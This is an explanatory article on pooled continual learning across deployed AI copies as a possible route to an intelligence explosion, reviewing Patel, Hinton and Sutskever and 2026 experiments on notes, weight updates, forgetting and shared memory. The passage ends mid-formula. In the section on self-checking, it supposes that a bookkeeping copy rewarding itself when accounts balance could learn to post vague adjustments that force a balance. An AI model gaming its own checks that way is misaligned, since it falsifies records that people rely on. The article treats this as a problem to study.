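# Pooled learning across deployed AI copies as a route to an intelligence explosion

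## The scenario and where it came from

Pooled learning across deployed copies is a proposed way for an AI model to improve through the work it does. A developer trains one model and runs many copies of it at once, each doing a job for a user or organisation. One copy might keep a building firm's books and learn over some months to match invoices to payments, tell a deposit from a sale, and chase missing receipts well before the tax deadline. Another might draw up hospital rosters and learn how many nurses a ward needs on a holiday weekend and which swaps the staff will accept. The developer then combines what the two copies learned, and from the next release every copy can do both jobs. With a million copies instead of two, a single model might acquire the working skills of a whole economy.

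The best-known statement of the idea comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Much of the essay explains why Patel thought AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever work a person can do) was some way off. But Patel also forecasts that once AI models can learn on the job, the world may see "a broadly deployed intelligence explosion", even if AI never speeds up AI research. An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in machine ability to far above the human level. In most accounts it starts in a laboratory, with AI systems that design better AI systems, whereas Patel expects it to start in workplaces such as offices and hospitals.

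### How a model learns

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers inside the model. Training adjusts these weights. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged.

During training, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, and works out the gradient: for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols,

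w_new = w − η g,

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the size of the step. A developer repeats this step a great many times.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower material, such as accounting tasks. Sometimes the developer leaves the main model unchanged and trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, which costs much less. Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution to a problem, and it learns nothing until then. A grader scores the solution, and the score becomes the training signal for every step that led to it.

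Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model is deployed. Current systems mostly lack it, and the conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) pointed out that many alignment and evaluation methods assume a single static base model.

### Patel's argument

Patel came to the subject through his frustration with using language models for his podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools on top of them to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and draft essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestion was better, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Patel argued that written notes for the next session could not make up for this, just as nobody could teach the saxophone by letting each student try once and giving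 the next student a page about what went wrong.

The forecast follows from imagining that weakness gone. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Deployed copies learn on the job as people do, from loose feedback, practice and their own mistakes.
2. Developers can combine what the copies learn.
3. Since the copies work throughout the economy, one model thereby learns every job.
4. All this needs no further algorithmic progress, meaning no new discoveries about how to build or train models.

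Patel concluded that such a model "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly". A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses people in every field. "Functionally" here means that the model need not reason better than an expert in any one field, as long as it has the experience of experts in all of them.

The promise about algorithmic progress is limited because the argument already assumes one large algorithmic advance, AI that learns on the job as well as a person does. In June 2025 Patel gave a 50% chance that this would arrive by 2032. His test case was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He also expected developers to release a broken early version well before one that learns like a human.

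Others were more hopeful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked, and that its researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November 2026, Patel still had no AI that could do the video editor's job. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said of OpenAI's GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". These problems are among the most famous in mathematics, so the gap between raw ability and learning on the job had, if anything, become more striking.

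The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, doubted that the saxophone comparison holds. A model can take in hundreds of thousands of words of notes and worked examples, look up far more, and build tools. A user can also send in "the exact same student in the same mental state" as often as they like. If Mowshowitz is right, much of learning on the job needs no change to the weights. Pooling, which here means any way of making one copy's learning available to all, would also be easier, because a developer can give every copy the same file.

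Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the word "rapidly" in a comment under Patel's essay, because learning a lot from a little experience might take a great deal of computation. He put the computation of a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon, more than three thousand times as many. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, using the same amount of computation, could therefore fit thousands of lifetimes into one training run and become vastly superhuman without needing a million workplaces. Greenblatt inferred that AI systems must either learn less from each experience than people do or use more computation to learn from it. This is a problem for the scenario, since a learner weak enough to need pooling is also slower or needs more computation than the premises assume.

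There is also a difficulty in the step to "every job", because much of what an employee learns is true or useful only in one place. Patel himself later gave a good example. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recalled a dinner with a biologist whose recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because the task depends on how that particular laboratory prepares its slides, and the next laboratory has its own small tasks. Adding such local knowledge to the shared model does little for copies elsewhere, though they might benefit from any general skill that comes with it, such as finding out quickly how a new workplace does things.

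### Hinton on minds that can be copied

The premise that copies can combine their learning has an older source. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, centred several talks on it in 2023. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explained that a digital computer keeps software separate from hardware, so the same weights can run on any number of machines. What a brain learns is tied to its own hardware and dies with it, and the same would be true of a low-power analog computer that exploits the quirks of its own components. A younger system of this kind can acquire an older one's knowledge only by imitating its outputs, a process Hinton called "slow and painful".

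Thousands of digital copies can share what they learn by looking at different datasets and then averaging the changes to their weights. A physicist has no comparable way to share a knowledge of quantum mechanics. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) records that Hinton had used the same argument for his lecture "Two Paths to Intelligence" that May. MIT Sloan quoted a shorter version: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

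The arithmetic shows why the shortcut works so well in training. Let N copies start from the same weights w, and let copy i compute a gradient g_i on its own batch of data. The developer averages the gradients and gives every copy the same update:

w_new = w − η (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N.

If the batches are equal in size, this is exactly the step a single model would take after seeing all N batches. The copies are then identical again and can repeat the process.

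Hinton said this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But those models learned that way before their release, from data their developers had assembled, and the copies became identical again after every update. The bookkeeping copy and the hospital copy would spend months learning separately. Their weights might diverge, and much of their feedback would be vague, late or wrong. Hinton makes a strong case that digital minds can share knowledge in a way that brains cannot, but his argument doesn't establish how well the sharing works after copies have spent a long time in different jobs.

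Some months before the June essay, Patel had extended the idea from training to AIs at work in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagined a company run by "mega-Sundar", a central AI in the role of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mega-Sundar sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn from customers, engineers and markets. Patel compared this to Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. He expected mega-Sundar to go beyond averaging by using written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the weights. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly described how such firms would work.

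His later versions are closer to current practice. The December 2025 essay relays a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that agents could do jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model. That model would absorb the lessons in batches through distillation, which means training it to reproduce what the agents can do. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, describes a base model that changes every day as it learns from millions of work sessions. He conceded there that merging many users' separately updated weights back into the main model may be harder than updating one user's copy, but he expected developers to manage it eventually.

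### The exchange with Sutskever

Patel raised the scenario with Sutskever in their November 2025 interview. Sutskever had reached a similar picture by criticizing the term AGI, which he said suggests a finished mind that can do everything. By that standard, a human is not an AGI, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning for the rest. A developer who built a safe superintelligence might therefore release something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would then learn programming or medicine. Its development would include trial and error during deployment.

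Patel suggested defining superintelligence as a mind that "can learn to do every single job", rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever answered "Yes". Under this definition, the main thing a developer has to build is the scenario's starting point, a learner at least as good as a person. Sutskever did not think that current methods had produced one. He said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and pointed to teenagers who learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. He believed that this human ability rests on some better principle of machine learning and that developers can find it. He declined to say what he thought the principle was, so listeners had little besides his reputation by which to judge the claim.

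Patel then asked Sutskever whether he expected broad deployment to cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, since firms would want such efficient workers, but that its speed was hard to predict because the world is big, its parts move at different speeds, and countries with friendlier rules would grow faster. He neither endorsed nor rejected the claim that pooling would set off an explosion. Some accounts treat the interview as agreement with Patel, and the two did agree that continual learning is important.

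### The research loop

Patel defined his scenario against a rival, the research loop, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI researchers, which then do the next round. If the gains come from better training methods, data and code, without improved chips, the result is a software-only intelligence explosion, or "software-only singularity". In the deployment loop, copies gain experience at ordinary work, the pooled model improves, and the developer sends out better copies. Each loop can speed up the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied under Patel's June essay that automated research would probably come first and would then deliver continual learning within the same year. In *AI 2027*, developers add a fine-tuning run every week, and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. Patel has since moved towards Kokotajlo's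 view, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects automated research to bring superintelligence by 2030.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Broadly deployed intelligence explosion" combines three claims, some of which could be true without the others. One, about breadth, is that a single model becomes competent at a very wide range of jobs. A model would satisfy this claim if it had the skills of a decent worker in every trade, from bookkeeping to hospital scheduling. Such a model would be worth a great deal of money, even if no specialist found it impressive.

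Another claim is that ability jumps once. Patel expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" when continual learning arrives. Such a jump could be large and still end. Suppose the first pooled release takes the model from fifty jobs to five thousand. Each later release would have fewer unfamiliar jobs left to learn. Patel has also said that returns from extra copies will probably diminish.

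To count as an explosion, growth must also speed itself up. Let A_n be the ability of the n-th release, on any chosen scale. If every release adds the same amount after the same interval, ability grows at a constant rate. Growth accelerates only if a higher A_n makes the next gain larger or shortens the cycle time, the interval between an experience in use and the release of a model that has learned from it. The hospital copy's lessons, for example, would have to help the model learn its next trade faster or bring it more and harder work to learn from. The June essay named no such mechanism, but Patel's predictions of August 2026 included one, in which the best model attracts more users and more complicated work, and the feedback makes it better still.

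Evidence for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. A model that mastered a thousand trades would show breadth, and if it arrived in a single release, it would also show a jump. But only a series of releases could show whether the gains were getting larger or coming faster. The following sections test the three claims separately, starting with what a single copy can learn from its work.

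## How one deployed copy learns from its work

Suppose the bookkeeping copy is recording a building firm's payments for March. It matches a £4,800 payment on the bank statement to an unpaid invoice for the same sum to the same customer, and marks the invoice as paid. The next day the office manager reverses the entry because the money was a deposit on a new job. The software logs the copy's instructions, its actions, the results and any feedback in an experience record. The copy will do better in April only if something turns this record into a lasting change, either in the copy's weights or in notes that it will read again.

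### From a correction to a lesson

How much a copy can learn from feedback at work varies widely. The manager's correction shows that the entry was wrong and what the right one was. An edit to a draft letter does the same, although the copy must work out which changes mattered. A failed test or a rejected report shows only that the work fell short. Often nobody responds, and the copy can only check its own work, for instance by seeing whether the accounts balance. That check would have missed the mislabeled deposit, because the sum was right.

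The next problem is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to the result. The March job might take forty actions, of which thirty-nine were fine. A common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), deals with this by repetition. The model tries the same task k times, and a grader gives attempt i a reward r_i. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average:

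A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k) / k.

Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage, A_i, is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. A useless step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one, but over many attempts it also appears in failures, and the effects roughly cancel. This method is easier to use in a laboratory than in an office because it needs repeated attempts at the same task. A firm closes its March accounts only once, for example, and would not let the copy do it 16 times to compare the results.

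A copy needs less repetition when it is corrected, because software can compare what it did with what it should have done. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) built a system that does this for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a database. After a failure, the software lists where the agent's actions differed from the correct ones, and the agent writes a single rule of the form "when this happens, do that". After a success, the software lists the actions that changed something, so that the rule does not just credit the last action. For the £4,800, a rule might be "when a payment matches an old invoice but the customer has recently signed a new contract, ask what the payment is for".

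### What a verdict and a correction are worth

Tablan and colleagues tested the system on 97 simulated banking conversations, in which the agent had to find the bank's rules among about 700 policy documents. The model's weights stayed fixed. The agent attempted every task four times, writing a note after each attempt that it could search during the next. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes based only on whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% with notes based on corrections. Notes based on corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

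Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks without notes. With corrections, it solved 22 of them at least once, and with verdicts only 5. After a failure, an agent given only a verdict could record what to avoid, but it had no way to know what would have worked. However, once Mistral had solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts, compared with 65% with corrections. Of the 16 tasks it solved with verdicts, it could also solve 11 without notes, which may explain the higher rate.

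These gains came almost entirely when the agent met the same situation again. On first attempts it did about as well as an agent with no notes, even though its store already held lessons from earlier tasks by the time it reached the later ones. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task tends to depend on its own rule. The grader was also always right, whereas an office manager sometimes makes mistakes. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. This kind of learning would still be useful to a firm whose customers keep raising the same problems, but it is weak evidence that a copy would get better at its job in general.

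### Notes and weights as stores

Notes may be short rules, longer documents or complete transcripts of earlier jobs. They can hold anything that can be put into words, and a copy can use them on its next task. Users can read, correct or delete them. Sharing a note only requires sending a file, even when the recipient is a different model. When Tablan and colleagues gave Claude's notes to Mistral, Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, compared with 17.0% when it used its own notes. Claude's success rate rose less with Mistral's notes, from 24.8% to 31.4%, mainly because Mistral had solved few tasks that Claude could not.

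The drawback of notes is that the model has to read them every time. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, is limited, and longer contexts take more computation. The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a rough idea of how much room there is for notes. If half of a one-million-token window is reserved for the task at hand (tokens are words or pieces of words), a copy that writes 10,000 tokens of permanent notes a day fills the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, it would take 500 days. Longer documents can stay on disk until the copy needs them, and the next release of the model can inherit the notes and tidy them up.

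Changed weights take up no room in the context window and can hold patterns that nobody knows how to describe, such as what makes an invoice look suspicious to an experienced bookkeeper. Another essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, adds that notes probably only recombine abilities a model already has, whereas training might form new ones. But training takes computation, a bad lesson is hard to find and remove, and an update for one purpose can make the model worse at another. Separate weights for each user are also more expensive to run, because providers lose much of the saving they get from processing many users' requests together through the same weights. An adapter keeps most of the weights in common, but it is made for one base model, so the developer would normally have to train it again for the next release.

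### A comparison on four kinds of work

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two stores directly. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, and worked through four sequences of related tasks, 109 tasks in all: fixing bugs in one code library, managing files through a suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one financial database. It made 16 attempts at each task, and the researchers scored all 16 before it could learn from them. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped with later ones, which the banking experiment could hardly show.

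The agent learned through context by rereading transcripts of its earlier attempts, and through weights by training an adapter with GRPO. The table gives the average percentage success rate over five task orders for the best-performing rule about which transcripts to keep.

| How the agent learned | Code library | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
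| Weights (GRPO) | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Transcripts of successes | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Transcripts gave more than twice the gain of weight updates. Using both scored 2.2 points higher than transcripts alone, but with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points, that difference is too small to show clearly that using both was better. Weight updates matched transcripts only on the database sequence, which had 44 tasks, twice as many as any other. Weight updates may catch up when there is more to learn from, but one sequence is weak evidence for that.

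Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried self-distillation (SDPO). A second version of the model sees a successful attempt, or the feedback, and acts as a teacher by rating each possible next token. The agent thus gets guidance at every step instead of one score at the end, but that guidance can mislead it. On its own, SDPO lowered the mean to 27.1%, below the result with no learning, and cut success with the apps from 57.7% to 44.8%.

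After learning from the transcripts, the agent searched the code less, looked up fewer instructions for the apps and surveyed fewer rooms of the laboratory, because it already knew these environments. It also skipped checks that it still needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without running one first. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. In a task that involved splitting an electricity bill between flatmates, the agent reread the payment requests at the end in 6% of attempts with transcripts alone and in 44% with GRPO as well. Its successes rose from 10 of 16 to all 16. The agent therefore seems to have learned mainly about its environments from the transcripts, while GRPO did more to make it check its work.

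A quite different method is to let the model edit its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a programming session for running tests. They blocked gradients and every form of training. The model found that many of its answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion; in one case the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times. Its best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of one type. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, mostly because the model finished more of its answers.

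The model had found and fixed a bad habit, but it had not learned new mathematics. It withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in that series. Each session also began from the original weights, so improvements did not build on one another. Smaller models did badly, with a nine-billion-weight version falling from 47.5% to zero. Self-editing is still far from a practical way for a copy to store what it learns from its work.

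### Forgetting and a remedy

Lessons in the weights are risky because the same weights hold everything else the model can do. Training on a new task moves the weights by −η g_new, where g_new is the gradient of the error on that task and η the step size. For a small step, the error on an old task changes by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new).

The dot product g_old · g_new multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, learning the new task also improves the old one, but if it is negative, the old error grows and nothing in the new data pushes it back down. Before release, developers avoid most of this by mixing all kinds of material in every stage of training. A copy that does only bookkeeping for six months doesn't get that mixture. Researchers call the resulting loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer reports that they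 first observed it in small networks more than 35 years ago.

The obvious remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old training material in with the new. It works, but the amount of old material to rehearse grows as the model learns more. An adapter leaves the main weights unchanged, so removing it restores the old model, but it can still impair the model's other abilities while active.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead restrict each update to a few weights that the model's other knowledge hardly depends on. They replace part of one layer of the model with a memory layer, a table of one million slots that each hold a list of trainable numbers. The model looks up only 128 slots for each token, so most facts leave most slots untouched. The remaining problem is to choose which of the slots in use are safe to change.

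For this they borrow a formula from document search, where it picks out words that are frequent in one document but rare elsewhere. The score of slot i is

s_i = (c_i / C) × log[(B + 1) / (b_i + 1)].

Here c_i is the number of times the model reads slot i while processing the new material, and C is the total number of reads. B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text (1,000 in this case), and b_i is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot i. A slot read in all 1,000 batches gets log(1001/1001) = 0, so it scores zero however often the model reads it in the new material. Such a slot probably does general work like grammar. For a slot read in only 9 background batches, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment).

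Lin and colleagues taught a model of 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on separate general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with an adapter and 11% with sparse updates, and with sparse updates it learned at least as much of the new material. Sparse updates also led to less forgetting when the model learned from a stream of Wikipedia passages. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to models that other developers had already trained. These models also learned quickly and forgot little, while full fine-tuning badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

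The 2025 results are strong for facts, but a copy could look up facts in its notes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and name skills such as coding, where looking things up helps less, as the next step. Whether a skill is stored in a few hundred slots, as a trivia answer is, remains an open question. If it is spread over many slots that other skills also use, restricting the update will protect the old abilities but may leave little room to learn the new one.

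### When agents read each other's notes

If notes are easy to pass on, copies can pool what they learn simply by keeping their notes in a shared folder. Two groups tested more careful versions of this in 2026.

In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a store of its own lessons and access to a shared one. Their software removes the original task and its answer from a lesson before sharing it. It then selects lessons for a new task by relevance and by how well other agents did after using them. On 301 questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52.2% with this system and 48.2% with no memory, a gain of 12 questions. Success at simulated household tasks rose from 84.7% to 88.7%, and on a small coding test the agent solved 32 of 60 problems instead of 30.

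The other results on GAIA are less favorable to notes. All five rival memory systems that Li and colleagues tested with the same model did worse than no memory, scoring between 41.9% and 47.5%. The agent scored 46.8% when it could read only its own lessons and 50.8% when it could read only the shared ones. A strong model already knows how to do much of the work, and an irrelevant lesson can mislead it, so a large pool of notes is useful only with a good way to choose among them.

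Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, looked more closely at when sharing helps. Their system, ShareMem, pools notes on how to do tasks but keeps each user's preferences separate. In one experiment, agents for 20 simulated users chose the next action on recorded web pages. One model, Qwen 3.6-27B, got 36.9% of steps right without notes, 43.1% with the user's own notes, and 47.2% with shared notes added. Sharing also raised the scores of three other models by 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points.

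Hu and colleagues then varied how much the user's own notes already covered. Sharing added 4.1 points when those notes contained nothing about the website. The gain fell to 1.3 points when the notes covered the website for about half of the tasks, and it disappeared when they covered it for nearly all. In the deployment loop, shared notes should therefore help a copy most in its first weeks at an unfamiliar job, and less and less after that.

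Sharing also did harm in two ways. First, it made low-quality notes more damaging. The notes in the main web experiment came from human demonstrations. When the researchers replaced these with recordings of the agents' own attempts, which were often faulty, success fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by only 1.5 points without it. Mistakes in shared notes did more damage in this test because those notes were usually about the website the agent was using, while the user's own notes usually were not.

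The other harm came from other users' preferences. In a coding test, the model Gemma scored 56.9 out of 100 with access to only its own user's requirements. With access to other users' requirements as well, it scored 50.1, even though the software labelled whose they were and told the model not to apply them. This is a small example of the problem of local knowledge. ShareMem shares only the general part of a lesson, such as "check how this user names variables", and keeps the specific answer in that user's own store. With this method Gemma scored 57.6, slightly higher than with its own user's requirements alone.

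Tidying the notes also helped. In one sample from the coding test, the agent scored 69.3 when the system merged and edited its shared notes down to 40, compared with 62.7 when the system only added notes and accumulated 462.

### Can notes carry a skill?

If Patel's saxophone argument is right, notes will not work as a substitute for practice. He gave an example from his own work in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He and the coding tool Claude Code found a way to make a program faster. The tool then condensed the session into a summary to save space, and afterwards it often undid the improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. Patel expected summaries to work even less well outside software engineering, because less of the work there is in text.

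Experiments from 2026 contradict the strong form of this argument. In the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, rereading old attempts helped more than training, and the benefit carried over to tasks the agent had not seen. Mistral's success rate more than quadrupled when it read another model's rules. Unlike a saxophone pupil, a language model starts with great general ability, so a page of notes often supplies the one thing it lacks.

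But a weaker form of the argument survives, and some of the same results support it. What passed from one task to the next was mostly knowledge that fits easily into words, such as where a file is, which rule applies or how an app works. Checking one's work is more like a skill, and the transcripts made the agent worse at it until training corrected the problem. The most successful notes in that study were full transcripts, which avoided the summarising that Patel complained about but used up space much faster. All of these tasks also took place in text, and none resembles learning what keeps a podcast audience watching.

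Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI considered the whole worry misplaced. Transformer reports that he thought developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives a reason he might be right. To write a good note, a model must guess what a fresh copy won't know and how it will react to the note, and early models were bad at this. Developers could also train this ability directly by having a model write notes after a task, giving them to a new copy, and rewarding the first copy according to how well the second one does.

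The evidence for Lambert's view is mixed. Corrections helped Claude Sonnet 5 more than the weaker Mistral (14.9 points versus 10.6), and of the models that tried to edit their own weights, only the largest succeeded. But GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with most kinds of notes than with none. In November 2026, Patel complained that GPT-6 still could not be his video editor, which also counts, so far, against the idea that scale alone will be enough.

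### A difference of degree

Patel argued that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning because someone must build a special practice environment for every small skill, whereas his editors notice things and improve. Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in a comment under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, saying that people at work probably do something close to reinforcement learning. They notice that something went well or badly, because a colleague tells them or because they look at the result, and they adjust. An AI could also train on feedback from colleagues and on its own review of results.

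On this account, current AI falls short in self-checking and sample efficiency, both of which are matters of degree. Self-checking requires the copy to judge its own work in a way that stays reliable once it trains on those judgements. If the bookkeeping copy rewards itself whenever the accounts balance, it may learn to post a vague adjustment that makes them balance. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each experience. For example, a person who mislabels one deposit may be careful with deposits for years. Greenblatt noted that AI was improving in both respects.

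The later experiments fit this description fairly well. In an early session, Fan and colleagues' self-editing model measured a gain of 7.3 points on its own practice problems, but the gain on new problems was 1.1 points. The two tests allowed answers of different lengths, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap may explain why the researchers then added a check on problems the model could not otherwise use. On sample efficiency, the agents trained with GRPO needed sixteen attempts per round to make modest progress, and Mistral learned very little from a bare verdict.

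If the shortfall is one of degree, a developer can make up for it with more training. Greenblatt expected AI companies to do this by building many practice environments, using a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and training on far more data than any person sees, because every copy can use what one model learns. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would handle Patel's transcripts and clips, but that no company had yet made this into an easy product. For many other tasks, he believed the main obstacle in mid-2025 was that AI agents still made too many basic errors, rather than that they couldn't learn on the job.

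### How far the technology had come by late 2026

Products released by early 2026 relied mainly on notes. ChatGPT and Claude save short memories about a user and insert them into later conversations, and coding agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. Transformer describes one product that changes the weights, Google's Vertex AI, which lets business customers train adapters for the Gemini models. The training is a separate job on data the customer has collected, so the copy does not learn as it works. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no leading model was then updating its weights from experience in use.

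Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that changes its own weights whenever it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays fixed. A successor, Hope, lets different parts of a model update at different speeds. In one experiment, models learned two little-known languages in succession, Manchu and Kalamang. A standard model lost the first language when it learned the second, while a version with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it. These systems were small. The largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, and Ali Behrouz, who led the work, doubted that it was enough to solve continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the new designs were probably just making models "forget a little bit less".

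Liu's own standard was higher. It required a system that gathers its training data from whatever happens to it, works out what problem it faces, and adds the lesson without losing old ones. In November 2026, *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* still described a language model that has just finished a task as "no better at the next similar task" than before. The paper presents a working loop for two narrow settings. In one, the model makes up its own exercises in predicting what a short program will print, and running the program shows whether it was right. In the other, which concerns the text editor Vim, a larger model writes the exercises and most of the successful solutions, so the learner is at first closer to copying a teacher than to learning from its own experience.

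Models can now invent their own practice problems when a computer can check the answers immediately. In 2025, Patel had written that a model inventing its own problems "just sounds really hard". A copy that edits videos has no such check. Its evidence of whether the audience liked a cut comes from viewing figures, which arrive days later and also depend on many other things.

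## Training one central model on everyone's experience

A copy that edits videos may be unable to judge its own cuts, but it doesn't have to learn by itself, because the developer can train one model on evidence from all the copies. Each copy can contribute records of its work or the changes that training has made to its weights. A copy that has become a specialist can also serve as a teacher for a general model.

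### Training on the records

The simplest procedure has five steps:

1. Each copy keeps an experience record of every task.
2. The developer drops the records that users have not agreed to share and those that would teach the model nothing.
3. Software turns each remaining record into a training signal.
4. The developer trains the main model on these signals, mixed with older material to limit forgetting.
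5. If the new version passes a set of tests, it replaces the old one in every copy.

The third step is the hard one, because logs of people's work have to be turned into training examples. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for code completion, where a model suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. The software records the text on either side of the cursor when the model makes a suggestion, then waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. It treats whatever code now fills the gap as the answer the model should have given. A larger model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, a checker removes faulty code and passwords, and the developers fine-tune the completion model on the rest.

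Over five months at the Chinese company Tencent, the share of the model's code suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so the model had learned more than Tencent's local habits. Part of the gain may come from learning when not to make a suggestion, which the training data also covered. The share of all code that came from the model rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside Tencent.

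A conversation leaves no finished product to copy, but the user's next message often shows what was wrong with the answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, applied self-distillation to these replies. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's reply. The software shows the same model x and o together and measures how likely each token of the old answer has become. Token i receives the score

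A_i = log [ p(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / p(y_i | x, y_<i) ],

where y_<i is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. A superfluous word that had a probability of 0.5 might now have one of 0.05. Its score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in future. If the user changes the subject instead, the scores stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

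The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 replies. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Its scores also rose from 14.0 to 15.5 on difficult math and coding prompts and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a broad knowledge test. The gains were small, but nobody had to grade any answers. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on math and coding.

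*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which extracts general lessons from deployment records as written notes, trains them into the model's weights, and deploys the improved model to gather better records. After training, the lessons no longer take up space in the context window. The method also suits the common case where the developer can read the log of a task but cannot access the customer's systems to run it again.

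### Averaging updates from many learners

Instead of sending its records away, a copy could train on them where it is and send back only the change in its weights. The gradient averaging that Hinton described requires an exchange after every training step. Federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017, allows many steps between exchanges. All copies start from the same weights w. Copy i trains for H steps on its own n_i examples and ends with weights w_i. A central server then computes

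w_new = (n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + … + n_N w_N) / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_N)

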